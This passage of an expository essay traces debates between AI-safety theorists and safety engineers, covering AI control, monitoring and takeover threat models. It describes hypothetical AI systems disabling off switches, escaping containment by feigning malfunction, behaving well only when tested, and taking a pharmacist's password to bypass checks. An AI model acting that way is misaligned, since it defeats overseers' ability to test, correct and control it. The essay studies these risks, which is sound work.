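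Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its environment, and that the real environment may not match the description. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this problem by proving things about how the machine reasoned rather than about the world. Steinhardt doubted that an intelligent system would have a small core, arguing that the brain is robust partly because almost none of its decisions come from a single place.

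Steinhardt also doubted that AI would contribute so much to its own development. In MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, he says that AIs below human level will not have a huge impact on the AIs that follow them, while Yudkowsky says that building a very powerful AI involves letting it optimize itself. If people approve each new version, they can stop making changes and test it for as long as they like, which the argument about rewriting assumes they cannot do.

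### When the first failure may be the last

In the January conversation, Steinhardt asked how a self-improving AI differed from a self-driving car. Muehlhauser answered that a self-improving AI would be so capable that "we can't just test it, turn it off, tweak it, test it again".

Aviation safety depends on being able to correct problems after a crash. A crash is final for the people on board, but investigators can look for the cause while the regulator grounds other aircraft of the same model, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "resilience" for the ability to recover and adapt after a failure. They recommend it for new technologies where some learning by doing is acceptable, but write that it does not directly apply where the risks are existential or irreversible. For those risks, they speculatively suggest a failure rate of around one in a trillion.

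Karnofsky objected that the discussion assumed someone would give a finished AI a goal and set it running. He expected people to have many chances to experiment first. He had proposed thinking of advanced AI as something like Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. He thought the problems MIRI was trying to solve with pure theory would be easier to solve in a laboratory, with an AI to experiment on.

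Amodei thought that people who only asked a machine questions could always switch it off. If its advice got worse gradually, they would stop following it, so he thought the real danger was a run of good advice followed by one catastrophic suggestion. Yudkowsky imagined people asking the machine what would happen if they switched it off, and the machine answering that tiny robots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said people should switch it off anyway, because leaving it on would require great confidence in its honesty.

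Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually in size, so that people could plot them on a chart. Steinhardt wanted to treat today's systems and those of later decades as points on a sliding scale, and to start with the easier problems. But he acknowledged that the harder ones might need entirely different work.

The argument therefore depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If they do, people will have learned a great deal before they build a machine that they must get right the first time. But earlier experience won't help much if new kinds of failure appear only above some level of ability, which is again the problem of context change. Even where failure is unacceptable, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest monitoring for near misses so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage.

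### A planner that searches for whatever passes

Muehlhauser argued that a superintelligence could work out which constraints people were likely to think of and find a way round them. Yudkowsky compared adding safeguards to playing whack-a-mole. He said that anyone can imagine a hammer for a particular mole, but there are a hundred moles unless the machine's values are right in the first place.

Suppose the hospital has two independent checks on its AI's plans, one by a program and one by a pharmacist, and each misses 1% of harmful plans. The chance that both miss the same plan is

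0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If the AI produced one harmful plan a year by accident, the hospital would wait 10,000 years, on average, for one to get through. But a planner that tries 100,000 harmful plans can expect ten to pass, and the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 0.99995

Butler and Finelli use the same formula for software that handles several inputs a second, where a tiny chance of error on each input adds up over a flight. A planner that searches also discards plans that fail and carries out one that passes.

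A third independent check that misses 1% of harmful plans would cut the chance of at least one passing to about 10%. But checks are seldom independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, but several failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. If the pharmacist misses 10% of the plans that the program has already missed, instead of 1%, an average of 100 harmful plans would pass.

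The calculation leaves out how operators would respond to the plans they reject. On average, the two checks would catch 99,990 of the 100,000 harmful plans, and operators would presumably notice. If they shut the AI down at the first harmful plan they caught, the chance that one had already passed would be only about one in 10,000, compared with about 1% if they let it try 100. Amodei proposed a similar limit on how many rounds of feedback an AI could go through before its designers had to change it significantly.

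A search is therefore most dangerous when the planner can run it privately, by predicting which plans the checks will reject. The first plan anyone else sees may then be one of the ten. The AI needs an accurate model of the checks to do this, which ordinary software lacks.

Yudkowsky described an AI that designs a facility for curing malaria and includes a second, small AI in the plans, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought that tools for reading the larger AI's internal state would reveal the small one, because the larger AI's forecasts would differ depending on whether the small one was there. Yudkowsky replied that someone might have forbidden the larger AI to look more than a year ahead, thinking this would make it safer. Amodei concluded that the difficulty of seeing inside an AI was the "linchpin" of their disagreement. Yudkowsky agreed that if safe AI turned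 out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because seeing inside an AI was easier too.

A system can get around a rule without intending to deceive anyone. Some years earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a bank whose lending software was not allowed to use race but learned to use something correlated with it. He told the group that, as far as he knew, this had since more or less happened.

Bloomfield and Rushby would place as little trust as possible in the AI itself. They would surround it with guards, which are simpler systems that monitor it and keep its behaviour within limits, and add further layers of defence in case a guard fails. Engineers can build some guards conventionally and assure them to a high standard, but others need AI themselves, for example to recognize other vehicles. A guard also needs a clear definition of unsafe behaviour, which is hard to write for something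 like manipulation.

Steinhardt suggested starting instead with a list of what the AI may do. If the hospital's software can only order listed drugs in limited quantities, it can search 100,000 plans without finding one that disables its off switch. The list would still have to rule out harmful combinations of permitted orders, and it would be much harder to write for an open-ended job such as designing an aircraft.

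### Borrowing from computer security

Yudkowsky did admire the habits of one engineering culture, that of computer security and cryptography. People in those fields, he said, invent an algorithm and then try to work out how to attack it. This habit of looking at a system as an attacker would is often called the security mindset. Yudkowsky named Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, as an example to follow. He found that people who proposed ways to make AI safe hardly ever asked how their own ideas could fail.

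Security engineering suited the early theorists because its practitioners already assume an intelligent adversary. If one wrong password in a trillion opens a door, a reliability engineer who expects people to type at random can ignore it, but an attacker who finds that password can use it every time. The failure rate in normal use is then a poor measure of the danger, as the one-in-10,000 figure was for the hospital's two checks.

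Bloomfield and Rushby describe security as being about how the surroundings affect a system, and dependability, which includes safety, as being about how the system affects its surroundings. The theorists combined the two. Like safety engineers, they feared harm to the surroundings, but they expected it to come from the system deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards, as an attacker would.

Yudkowsky's critics doubted that his habit of self-criticism was rare. Steinhardt said that he might lack the habit, since his adviser yelled at him for not criticizing his own ideas enough, but that his adviser at least had it. Karnofsky added that a field often has this skill even when individuals lack it. He thought the skill was standard in established fields, and that people neglected it here because they did not take the subject seriously. Yudkowsky agreed that researchers have an incentive to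 criticize one another's theories. He also conceded that he had not been especially self-critical, but had assumed from the start that the problem was too hard for his first ideas to work.

The theorists adopted the attitude of security more than its practice. A cryptographer can publish a cipher and invite strangers to break it, but in 2013 there was no superintelligence to attack, so the theorists could only attack one another's proposals. Security engineers also state what they assume the attacker can do. Cipher designers usually assume that the attacker knows the method but not the key, and has limited computing power. When Steinhardt complained that all the examples involved shallow machines, Yudkowsky invited him to specify a deeper architecture and promised to "break that one, too". Without an agreed limit on the adversary's abilities, it was hard to see what design could have passed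 that test.

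## What aviation, nuclear and medical engineers did about AI, and why few joined the debate

Some engineers in these fields had worked on the safety of AI since the 1980s, when the term often meant expert systems, programs that apply large sets of if-then rules collected from human specialists. NASA hoped that such programs would monitor a space station around the clock and advise pilots in emergencies. In 1986 its Langley Research Center began looking for ways to show when people could trust these programs with lives.

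Johnson explains in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems* why the usual methods fitted expert systems badly. Developers of ordinary flight software start from a specification and check the program against it. The builders of an expert system often worked out what it should do only while building it, and someone reading its rules one at a time could not easily see how they would interact. The Langley team therefore wanted developers to write down what the system should do and what it must never do, and to grade each statement by how much harm would result if it were false. Developers would check the most critical statements, such as that the system would not crash the plane, with rigorous methods such as mathematical proof.

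To keep the project affordable, the team left out systems that learn. It thought researchers could realistically tackle these only after significant advances elsewhere. This was sensible in the 1980s, but the AI systems that later became powerful were learning systems.

### The worst it can do

Langley also commissioned a survey from John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) reviews how engineers measure and test conventional programs, considers which of their methods would suit AI, and ends with recommendations for research.

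For conventional software, engineers could forecast how quickly debugging would reduce the failure rate. In one of Rushby's examples, a program fails ten times an hour at first and will fail 100 times in total before its developers have removed every fault. After ten hours of running, it will have failed about 63 times, and the rate will have dropped to 3.7 an hour. Nobody could make such a forecast for an expert system. Rushby found no systematic failure data for any AI software, and thought it would be rash to guess whether its failure rate would drop in the same way.

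Rushby proposed writing separate requirements for an AI system's desired competency, or how well it should perform, and its minimum competency, or the worst performance allowed. One example was a program that decides how to load cargo planes. Its developers might say only that it generally gets as much on board as an experienced quartermaster, but guarantee that it never puts the plane's centre of gravity outside the allowed range. For the hospital's ordering software, the desired competency might be to order as well as a good pharmacist, and the minimum might be never to cancel a ward's last insulin order.

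In the workshop paper *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems: How Bad Can It Get?*, Rushby (1988) wrote that for many systems the important question is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well they work. The early theorists later asked much the same question about superintelligence. But Rushby assumed that designers could state a limit and build a system that kept to it, whereas the theorists expected a superintelligence to look for a way round any limit that conflicted with its goal.

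Rushby concluded that software with the strictest requirements should behave in the least "AI-like" way. For critical uses, he wanted developers to abandon expert systems whose rules had no causal model behind them, because nobody could explain why such rules worked. He also recommended systematic test methods, the collection of failure data, and research on system structures that would guarantee a minimum level of competence. Sometimes a simple formula might replace the AI. In a study of hailstorm forecasts that Rushby cites, an expert system scored 0.38 on a measure of forecasting skill across 453 cases, and a linear formula fitted to 75 known cases scored 0.36.

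NASA then gave Rushby a real program to examine, a prototype for detecting faults in an astronaut's 24-thruster jetpack and switching to backup controls. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, found errors in the program but also realized that it was not AI in any meaningful sense. Of its 104 rules, 73 listed which thrusters should fire for which command, and the rest mostly followed a fixed procedure. They rewrote it in BASIC, a simple language for beginners. They thought other NASA "expert systems" might also turn out to be ordinary programs, so some of what engineers learned from assuring "AI" in these years may have been about conventional software.

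### A duty of care in medicine

In Britain, John Fox was building AI systems to help doctors make decisions. He had trained as an experimental psychologist and joined a cancer research charity in 1981. In the early 1990s, a few years after the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had given patients massive overdoses, he set up a project called RED, for Rigorously Engineered Decisions, to design AI that people could trust in safety-critical work.

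The work led to *Safe and Sound*, a book Fox and Subrata Das published in 2000. *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001) summarizes its three parts. The first presents PROforma, a language in which developers write medical decisions and care plans as statements in formal logic. The second discusses how autonomous software should manage hazards, and the third covers the mathematics of PROforma. Fox and Das chose logic because they wanted design tools that could give some guarantee of quality for software used on real patients.

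Fox and Das also looked beyond hospitals, warning in their preface that AI has "unprecedented potential to create havoc as well as benefit" and calling for a "safety culture" among its developers. MIRI quoted the preface in its August 2013 blog post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*.

That culture did not develop. In MIRI's 2014 interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox recalled assuming that AI researchers would accept a duty of care, as makers of drugs and medical equipment must, and called this naive. He said commercial suppliers had concentrated on getting and keeping customers, and that safety "always takes a back seat". He thought AI would probably need regulation like the pharmaceutical industry's, partly because proving a product safe is expensive and may reveal that it doesn't work as well as its maker claims.

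### MIRI asks the engineers

Muehlhauser's October 2013 suggestion to look at what safety-critical specialists require led to nothing, but he had already started looking himself. His August post, which cites both Rushby and Fox, reports a common view that testing gives some confidence in a system, but that engineers can do more if they can see how it works, which is difficult with neural networks. Muehlhauser wondered whether logical rules would stay easier to understand as their number grew, since 100,000 rules might be no clearer than a statistical model of the same size.

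He then interviewed specialists. Armando Tacchella, an engineer at the University of Genoa, had worked out how to prove limits on the output of a small neural network. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, he explains the method. Suppose that a small network in the hospital's software decides how many boxes to order, and must never order more than 500:

1. The engineer builds a cruder version of the network that takes ranges of inputs and gives ranges of outputs. Its ranges always include whatever the real network would do.
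2. A program tries to prove that the crude version never goes above 500. If it succeeds, the real network never does either.
3. If it fails, it produces a range of inputs that might cause trouble, and the engineer tries inputs from that range on the real network.
4. If the real network orders more than 500 boxes, the engineer has found a fault. If it doesn't, the crude version was too crude, and the engineer refines it and starts again.

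The loop might never end in theory, but Tacchella said it often ended in practice. The proof covers every possible input, which no amount of testing could do, but it would not show that 400 boxes was a sensible order or what any part of the network was doing.

Muehlhauser described this as working from the "bottom up", extending methods that already suit today's systems. MIRI worked from the "top down", imagining the AI of several decades ahead and using that to guide its research. Tacchella admitted to an engineer's bias towards the bottom-up approach, but thought the top-down one could lay the groundwork for more tangible results.

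Gerwin Klein had led the verification of seL4, the operating-system core that Muehlhauser used as a model for a safe AI. He told MIRI that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while Linux has a few million, and that its designers had planned for verification from the start. For autonomous vehicles, he recommended a complex controller to drive and a much simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, to take over if the vehicle leaves its safe limits. A drone's simple controller might just land it in a free spot.

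In the interview *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, lists methods that software safety experts recommend, including Leveson's systems approach. He then asks Schell, a veteran of American military computer security, for an equivalent list for security. Schell answers about security, and Leveson's work does not come up again. Muehlhauser had at least heard of system safety by June 2014, so ignorance alone cannot explain why MIRI didn't adopt it.

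MIRI described these methods without applying them to its own research on ideal agents. Its followers had heard even less about them. MIRI posted its 2014 essay on safety engineering to LessWrong with a note that the discussion of verification methods was probably the only part new to regular readers.

### Why few engineers joined

Nobody seems to have surveyed safety engineers about superintelligence in these years. The evidence for why most stayed out of the debate comes from a few interviews with people willing to talk to MIRI, and from how the profession works.

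One reason few of these engineers joined the debate is that their methods need a design and a known setting. In a 1993 paper that MIRI quotes, Fox wrote that hazard analysis, formal proof, testing and fault-tolerant design all depend on designers predicting the conditions in which people will use the system. Fox thought this unrealistic even for the software of the time. No one had a design for a superintelligence, which was also one of MIRI's reasons for doing theory.

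The lack of a design may have kept engineers away, but this is only an inference, and Schell's experience suggests that it didn't have to. In the early 1970s a US panel planned a research programme on computers that would hold secret data while serving people not cleared to see it, and its members expected the work to take a decade or two. But the panel already had computers to study and a military sponsor that wanted the result.

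Money is the next reason, and the direct evidence comes from computer security. Schell said that American executives gain less from an investment the longer it takes to pay off. Intel had built security features into its chips in anticipation of demand and got a poor return. He also described companies with an interest in leaving problems unsolved. Much of the security industry's revenue comes from flaws in other firms' products, and he had heard of aerospace firms discouraging reusable solutions because they made money solving the same problem again for each customer.

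Safety engineers probably faced similar incentives, though this is an inference. Regulators require certification for particular products, and manufacturers pay for it because they cannot sell the product otherwise. In 2010 no manufacturer had a superintelligent system to sell, and no regulator was asking for evidence about one. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 National Academies report, still focused on learning systems in products such as cars and aircraft. It did not focus on chatbots, although it acknowledged that they can also do harm.

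Engineers also dealt with AI by keeping it out of critical systems. Rushby, for example, concluded that the most critical software should be the least AI-like. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades software techniques at four levels of required safety. At every level except the lowest, it lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended". This entry doesn't cover other uses of AI, and developers may still use a discouraged technique if they can justify it. Keeping AI out protects a reactor or an aircraft well. Presumably, it also means that an engineer who follows the rules gets little practice in making AI safe, and has no professional reason to think about AI built outside the regulated industries.

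Finally, many engineers probably thought superintelligence was too remote to worry about. Klein said in 2014 that autonomous programs that do their own reasoning were "closer to science fiction than reality". He added that if a system can do something truly unexpected, by definition nobody can verify that it is safe. Fox told MIRI that most working AI professionals either saw safety as irrelevant to interesting science or regarded the issues as science fiction. But Fox was describing AI researchers, and Klein is only one verification expert, so their comments are thin evidence of what engineers in general thought.

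Fox, an engineer with decades of practical experience, said that the challenges of his next generation of medical software were beginning to resemble those that worried people who wrote about superintelligence. He thought a standard hazard study could probably cope with a household robot, which can do only a few things. But like the theorists, he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques, including his own, could guarantee the safety of a medical superintelligence, let alone one used in many fields.

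### Engineering in name and in method

The theorists did not do much to invite engineers in. Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering" and called for decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists to join it, "among other specialists". They did not mention the people who already called themselves safety engineers. (This Fox is Joshua Fox, then a research associate at the Singularity Institute, not the medical researcher.)

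Their main goal was a machine whose goals match what people want and which can prove that each of its own upgrades is safe, even after thousands of them. They argued that constraints on behaviour have no value against a machine clever enough to get round them. This argument rules out most of what a system safety engineer would try first. They did not analyse hazards, draw a fault tree or estimate a failure rate.

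Yampolskiy and Fox do borrow from computer security. One of their stopgaps is to confine an AI and let it answer only "safe questions", whose possible answers people have prepared in advance. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks the AI which to test first. A bad answer wastes three years, but the AI didn't design either cure, so it can't hide a scheme in one, and its reply of one bit per cure is too short to hide much of a message. Like other theorists, they expected such confinement to fail eventually against a superintelligence.

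The Future of Humanity Institute's work on unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, used more of the engineers' material. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for how far a possible mistake in the argument should change a risk estimate. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

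Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, so the true risk is about a thousand times what the report claims.

To judge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked separately at errors in theories, models and calculations. For calculations, they used engineering failures such as the Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. They also used hospital records, in which nurses and doctors got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. People who estimate risks are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubted they were many orders of magnitude better, and thought one mistake per thousand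 simple calculations was a reasonable guess.

Their remedy, a second, independent argument for the same conclusion, resembles redundancy. If each argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. As with redundant parts, this works only if the arguments don't share a flaw. The paper contains no fault tree or hazard analysis, but its use of past failures as data is closer to engineering practice than anything in Yampolskiy and Fox.

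### A fault tree for superintelligence

Nuclear engineers' main contribution to the debate was indirect, through the fault tree, which they had used for decades to study reactor accidents. Barrett and Baum, who worked at a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, drew one for superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016).

The event at the top of their tree is a superintelligence causing a major global catastrophe. They consider only machines that arise when people build a "seed" AI that then repeatedly improves itself, which they call takeoff. An AND junction joins six conditions two levels below the top, so removing any one of them prevents this kind of catastrophe.

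| Condition | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | Physics or human ability rules it out |
| Someone builds a seed AI | Review boards stop every such project |
| Containment fails | People or other AIs keep the machine from gaining enough power to dominate the world |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Designers prove the goals safe, or train the machine successfully as it grows |
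| The AI does not make its own goals safe | A sufficiently intelligent machine becomes cooperative by itself |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Someone can still make a threat that it takes seriously |

The third condition, "containment fails", has two main branches. In the first, limits on takeoff fail and the machine becomes superintelligent. In the second, containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, either because the developers build none or because the machine escapes from what they build.

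Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. But invented numbers show how the tree works. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the developers build no containment, and a 0.1 chance that the machine escapes if they do. Containment of the superintelligence then fails with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If the limits on takeoff also have a 0.5 chance of failing, and the two branches are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.10. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.60. Barrett and Baum's wording supports both calculations. They write that containment fails if one branch "or" the other fails, but their next sentence requires the machine both to take off and to be uncontained. The lower figure fits their definition better, because they count any measure that stops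 the machine from gaining power as containment.

The branch for human attempts to make the goals safe is larger. Developers might rely on mathematical proof, on training the AI during takeoff, or on something else. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is mistaken, the implementation has a bug, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each can happen before or during takeoff, so the bottom of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 possible failures. Barrett and Baum also mark where people could intervene. For example, encouraging safety research could affect all 30, though it might help much more before takeoff than during it, when there may be no time to develop a better theory.

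This is a real use of an engineering method, but the tree's contents come from the theorists. Barrett and Baum took its structure from published writing on superintelligence, not from a design or from accident records. Their example of a mistaken theory is Omohundro's chess machine, and the ways they give for an AI to escape containment, such as pretending to malfunction so that someone switches the containment off, come from Bostrom. An engineer could look up how often a pump or valve in a reactor's fault tree breaks, but there is no such rate for escapes by a machine that is searching for a way out.

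The tree did make one gap in the theory plain. In a second version of the branch about goals, Barrett and Baum list measures that developers could build into the seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay fixed as the machine improves, and openness to training. They could not tell whether a safe machine would need all of these or only one, so they labelled the junctions "AND/OR?". The answer greatly affects the risk. Suppose four independent measures each fail one time in five. If any one is enough, the goals are unsafe only when all four fail, which happens 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If all four are needed, the goals are unsafe whenever any one fails, which happens 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

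Barrett and Baum hoped that later researchers would supply the missing numbers. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, reported that analyses of catastrophic AI risk were still hard to use for deciding which safeguards to prioritise or how much risk to accept.

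## What the agent model made easy to see, and how far events bear it out

Much of the danger in Barrett and Baum's fault tree comes from a machine that does exactly what its makers told it to. People worried about such machines long before anyone described one as an expected-utility maximizer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won "on points" but sacrificed every other interest the country had, including its survival.

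Wiener also gave the everyday example of a bottle factory run by a program that maximizes production. Its owner goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in the factory breaks, so a reliability engineer would have nothing to repair. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

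Wiener worried about a machine's speed as much as its purpose. A machine may be open to human criticism in principle, but the criticism is useless if it comes after the machine has finished. He compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can't sense the position of their bodies. The theorists later concentrated on machines that disable their off switch, but Wiener's operators lose control even when the switch works, because they don't know when to press it.

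Wiener reached these conclusions without assuming an ideal agent. He thought von Neumann's theory of perfect play described real game-playing machines poorly. Like good human players, these machines relied on incomplete rules of thumb, and some machines adjusted their rules by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, one kind of checkers program could beat its programmer. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener’s paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”* remarks on how strongly his warnings overlap with the forum's own. This overlap shows that someone can share the theorists' main worry without using their model.

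### Two failures and a lost spacecraft

In a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) described two ways to get an AI's goal wrong. In a philosophical failure, people build what they meant to build, but it was the wrong thing to want. For example, they might build a machine that brings about communism because they believed it would make everyone happy. In a technical failure, the machine does not work the way its makers think it does.

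Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for machines that would learn to want human happiness. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might learn to want smiling faces instead, an example he used again in 2013. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a response to a draft of the chapter, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as a framework that separated a machine's motives from its means, a separation Yudkowsky also made. The two men disagreed about whether the training would work, but both treated a machine's goal as separate from its intelligence.

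In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson reaches a similar conclusion from accident reports. She finds that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. One of her cases is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost contact with as it reached the planet in December 1999.

The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor send a brief false signal. The software stored the signal. At 40 metres, when it began to act on the sensors, it found a record of a landing and cut the engines. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second, and Martian gravity adds 3.7 metres per second every second, so it hit the ground at

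√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

instead of the planned 2.4. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could call this only the most probable cause. Engineers on the project knew that the legs could produce false signals, but the written software requirements did not describe them. Leveson therefore counts the lander as an accident in which the legs and the software both did what their requirements asked.

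In Yudkowsky's terms this is a technical failure, because the program did not do what its makers thought it would. His category covers both coding errors and gaps in the requirements, which Leveson separates because different people have to fix them. Philosophical failure has no close equivalent in her work. A safety engineer can warn NASA that its lander will crash, but judging whether NASA should want to go to Mars is not part of the job.

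### A better objective or an enforced constraint

Leveson and the theorists both expect harm from machines that meet their specifications, but they disagree about the remedy. The theorists would give the lander a better objective, such as reaching the ground intact, and the means to work out how to achieve it. That lander would estimate the probability that it had landed, and would discount a signal from the legs while its radar still showed an altitude of 40 metres. It could cope with false signals that nobody had programmed it to handle.

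A system safety engineer would write down the constraint that the engines must not stop above the surface, and make something or someone responsible for enforcing it. For example, the software could discard any signal from before the last few metres of the descent. The engineer would also ask why people who knew about the false signals had not made sure that the programmers knew too.

The constraint covers only a danger that somebody foresaw, but people can check it before launch. An objective also applies to cases that nobody foresaw, and so do any mistakes in it. For a lander, the constraint is clearly the better choice. Its advantage shrinks as the machine's job becomes more open-ended, because the list of constraints gets longer and less complete.

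Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had doubted that coherence arguments prove much about goals, read Leveson's book and enjoyed it. Her method treats any controller of a process, whether a person, a device or a program, as having a goal, a set of possible actions, a model of the process and a way to sense it. Many accidents begin when that model is wrong, as when the lander recorded a landing that had not happened. The controller resembles the theorists' agent, except that people choose the controller's goal and list its actions.

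Shah thought Leveson's ideas would help with AI's effects on society, which has the layers of organization that her method needs. One of his examples was a rule requiring AI systems to report potentially important new technologies to a committee. He expected her ideas to help less with making a single AI try to do what its operator wants. A neural network, like a mathematical maximizer, is close to being one piece. Researchers could find parts of an image-recognition network that respond to edges and others that respond to dogs' faces, but they had no good way to describe or control the levels in between. That left them to work on the incentives they gave the whole network.

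But Shah also described his own work in Leveson's terms. He wrote that "The AI system tries to do what its operator wants" is a constraint, and a useful building block for enforcing others. If he is right, the theorists' remedy is part of the engineers' remedy, but a part the engineers did not know how to supply.

### What the engineers' categories lacked

Engineers usually describe a component as something that can break, wear out or carry out a mistaken requirement, and its behaviour does not depend on predicting what testers will do next. They had met products that behaved differently under test, but as fraud by the people who made them. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

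The agent model made it easy to see how a machine could mislead its testers without anyone designing it to. An agent that cares about future outcomes has to predict what its testers will do, just as it predicts the rest of the world. If a bad result would lead them to change it or switch it off, it has a reason to do well on the test, whatever it intends to do afterwards.

This changes what a clean record is worth. Suppose the hospital's developers think there is a 10% chance that their new software has a harmful goal. They run 1,000 tests and see no harm. If harmful software would misbehave at random in 1% of tests, the chance of such a clean record is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. The probability that the goal is harmful falls from 10% to

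(0.1 × 0.00004) / (0.1 × 0.00004 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.000005

or about one in 200,000. But if harmful software recognizes every test and behaves well in it, a clean record is certain either way, and the probability stays at 10%. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, only 100 of the tests carry any information, and the probability falls to about 4%.

Engineers' methods could also miss ways that a system might pursue its goal. A hazard analyst lists the actions a component can take, usually by working from its design. Omohundro's argument about resources implies that a capable agent will look for actions not on that list. The hospital's software, for instance, might acquire a pharmacist's password because orders under the pharmacist's name go through without a check.

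### A wrong goal or a hot mess

The ideal agent errs consistently, in the direction of its goal. Real AI systems may instead be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of error dominates. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a ward needs 100 boxes of gauze, and three programs order it:

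| Order | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 102 or 114, equally often | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

All three programs are equally inaccurate, but the first resembles a machine with a slightly wrong goal, while the last is what the researchers call a "hot mess".

The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about its own disconnection. An agent with a settled interest in staying on, or in appearing not to care, would have answered more consistently.

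The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer-than-average attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks were quicker to learn what to minimize than to learn to minimize it steadily.

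Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. If the second program in the table calculates four orders independently and places their average, its variance falls from 36 to 9 while its bias stays the same, so its error-incoherence falls from 36% to 12%. Averaging is harder for an AI that acts in the world, because it usually cannot take an action four times and keep the average.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues forecast that capable AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their February 2026 summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This failure is much more like the accidents that reliability engineers study than like an AI that relentlessly maximizes paperclips.

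The researchers note an important exception to their forecast. Some bias comes from the model's failure to pursue the goal it was trained on, and some from developers choosing the wrong goal for training. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they measured almost none of the second kind. Where the training goal is badly specified, they expect the second kind to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. The study is therefore evidence against the prediction that machines will steadily pursue goals nobody gave them, but not against the danger in Wiener's bottle factory example, where the machine pursues a badly chosen goal it was given.

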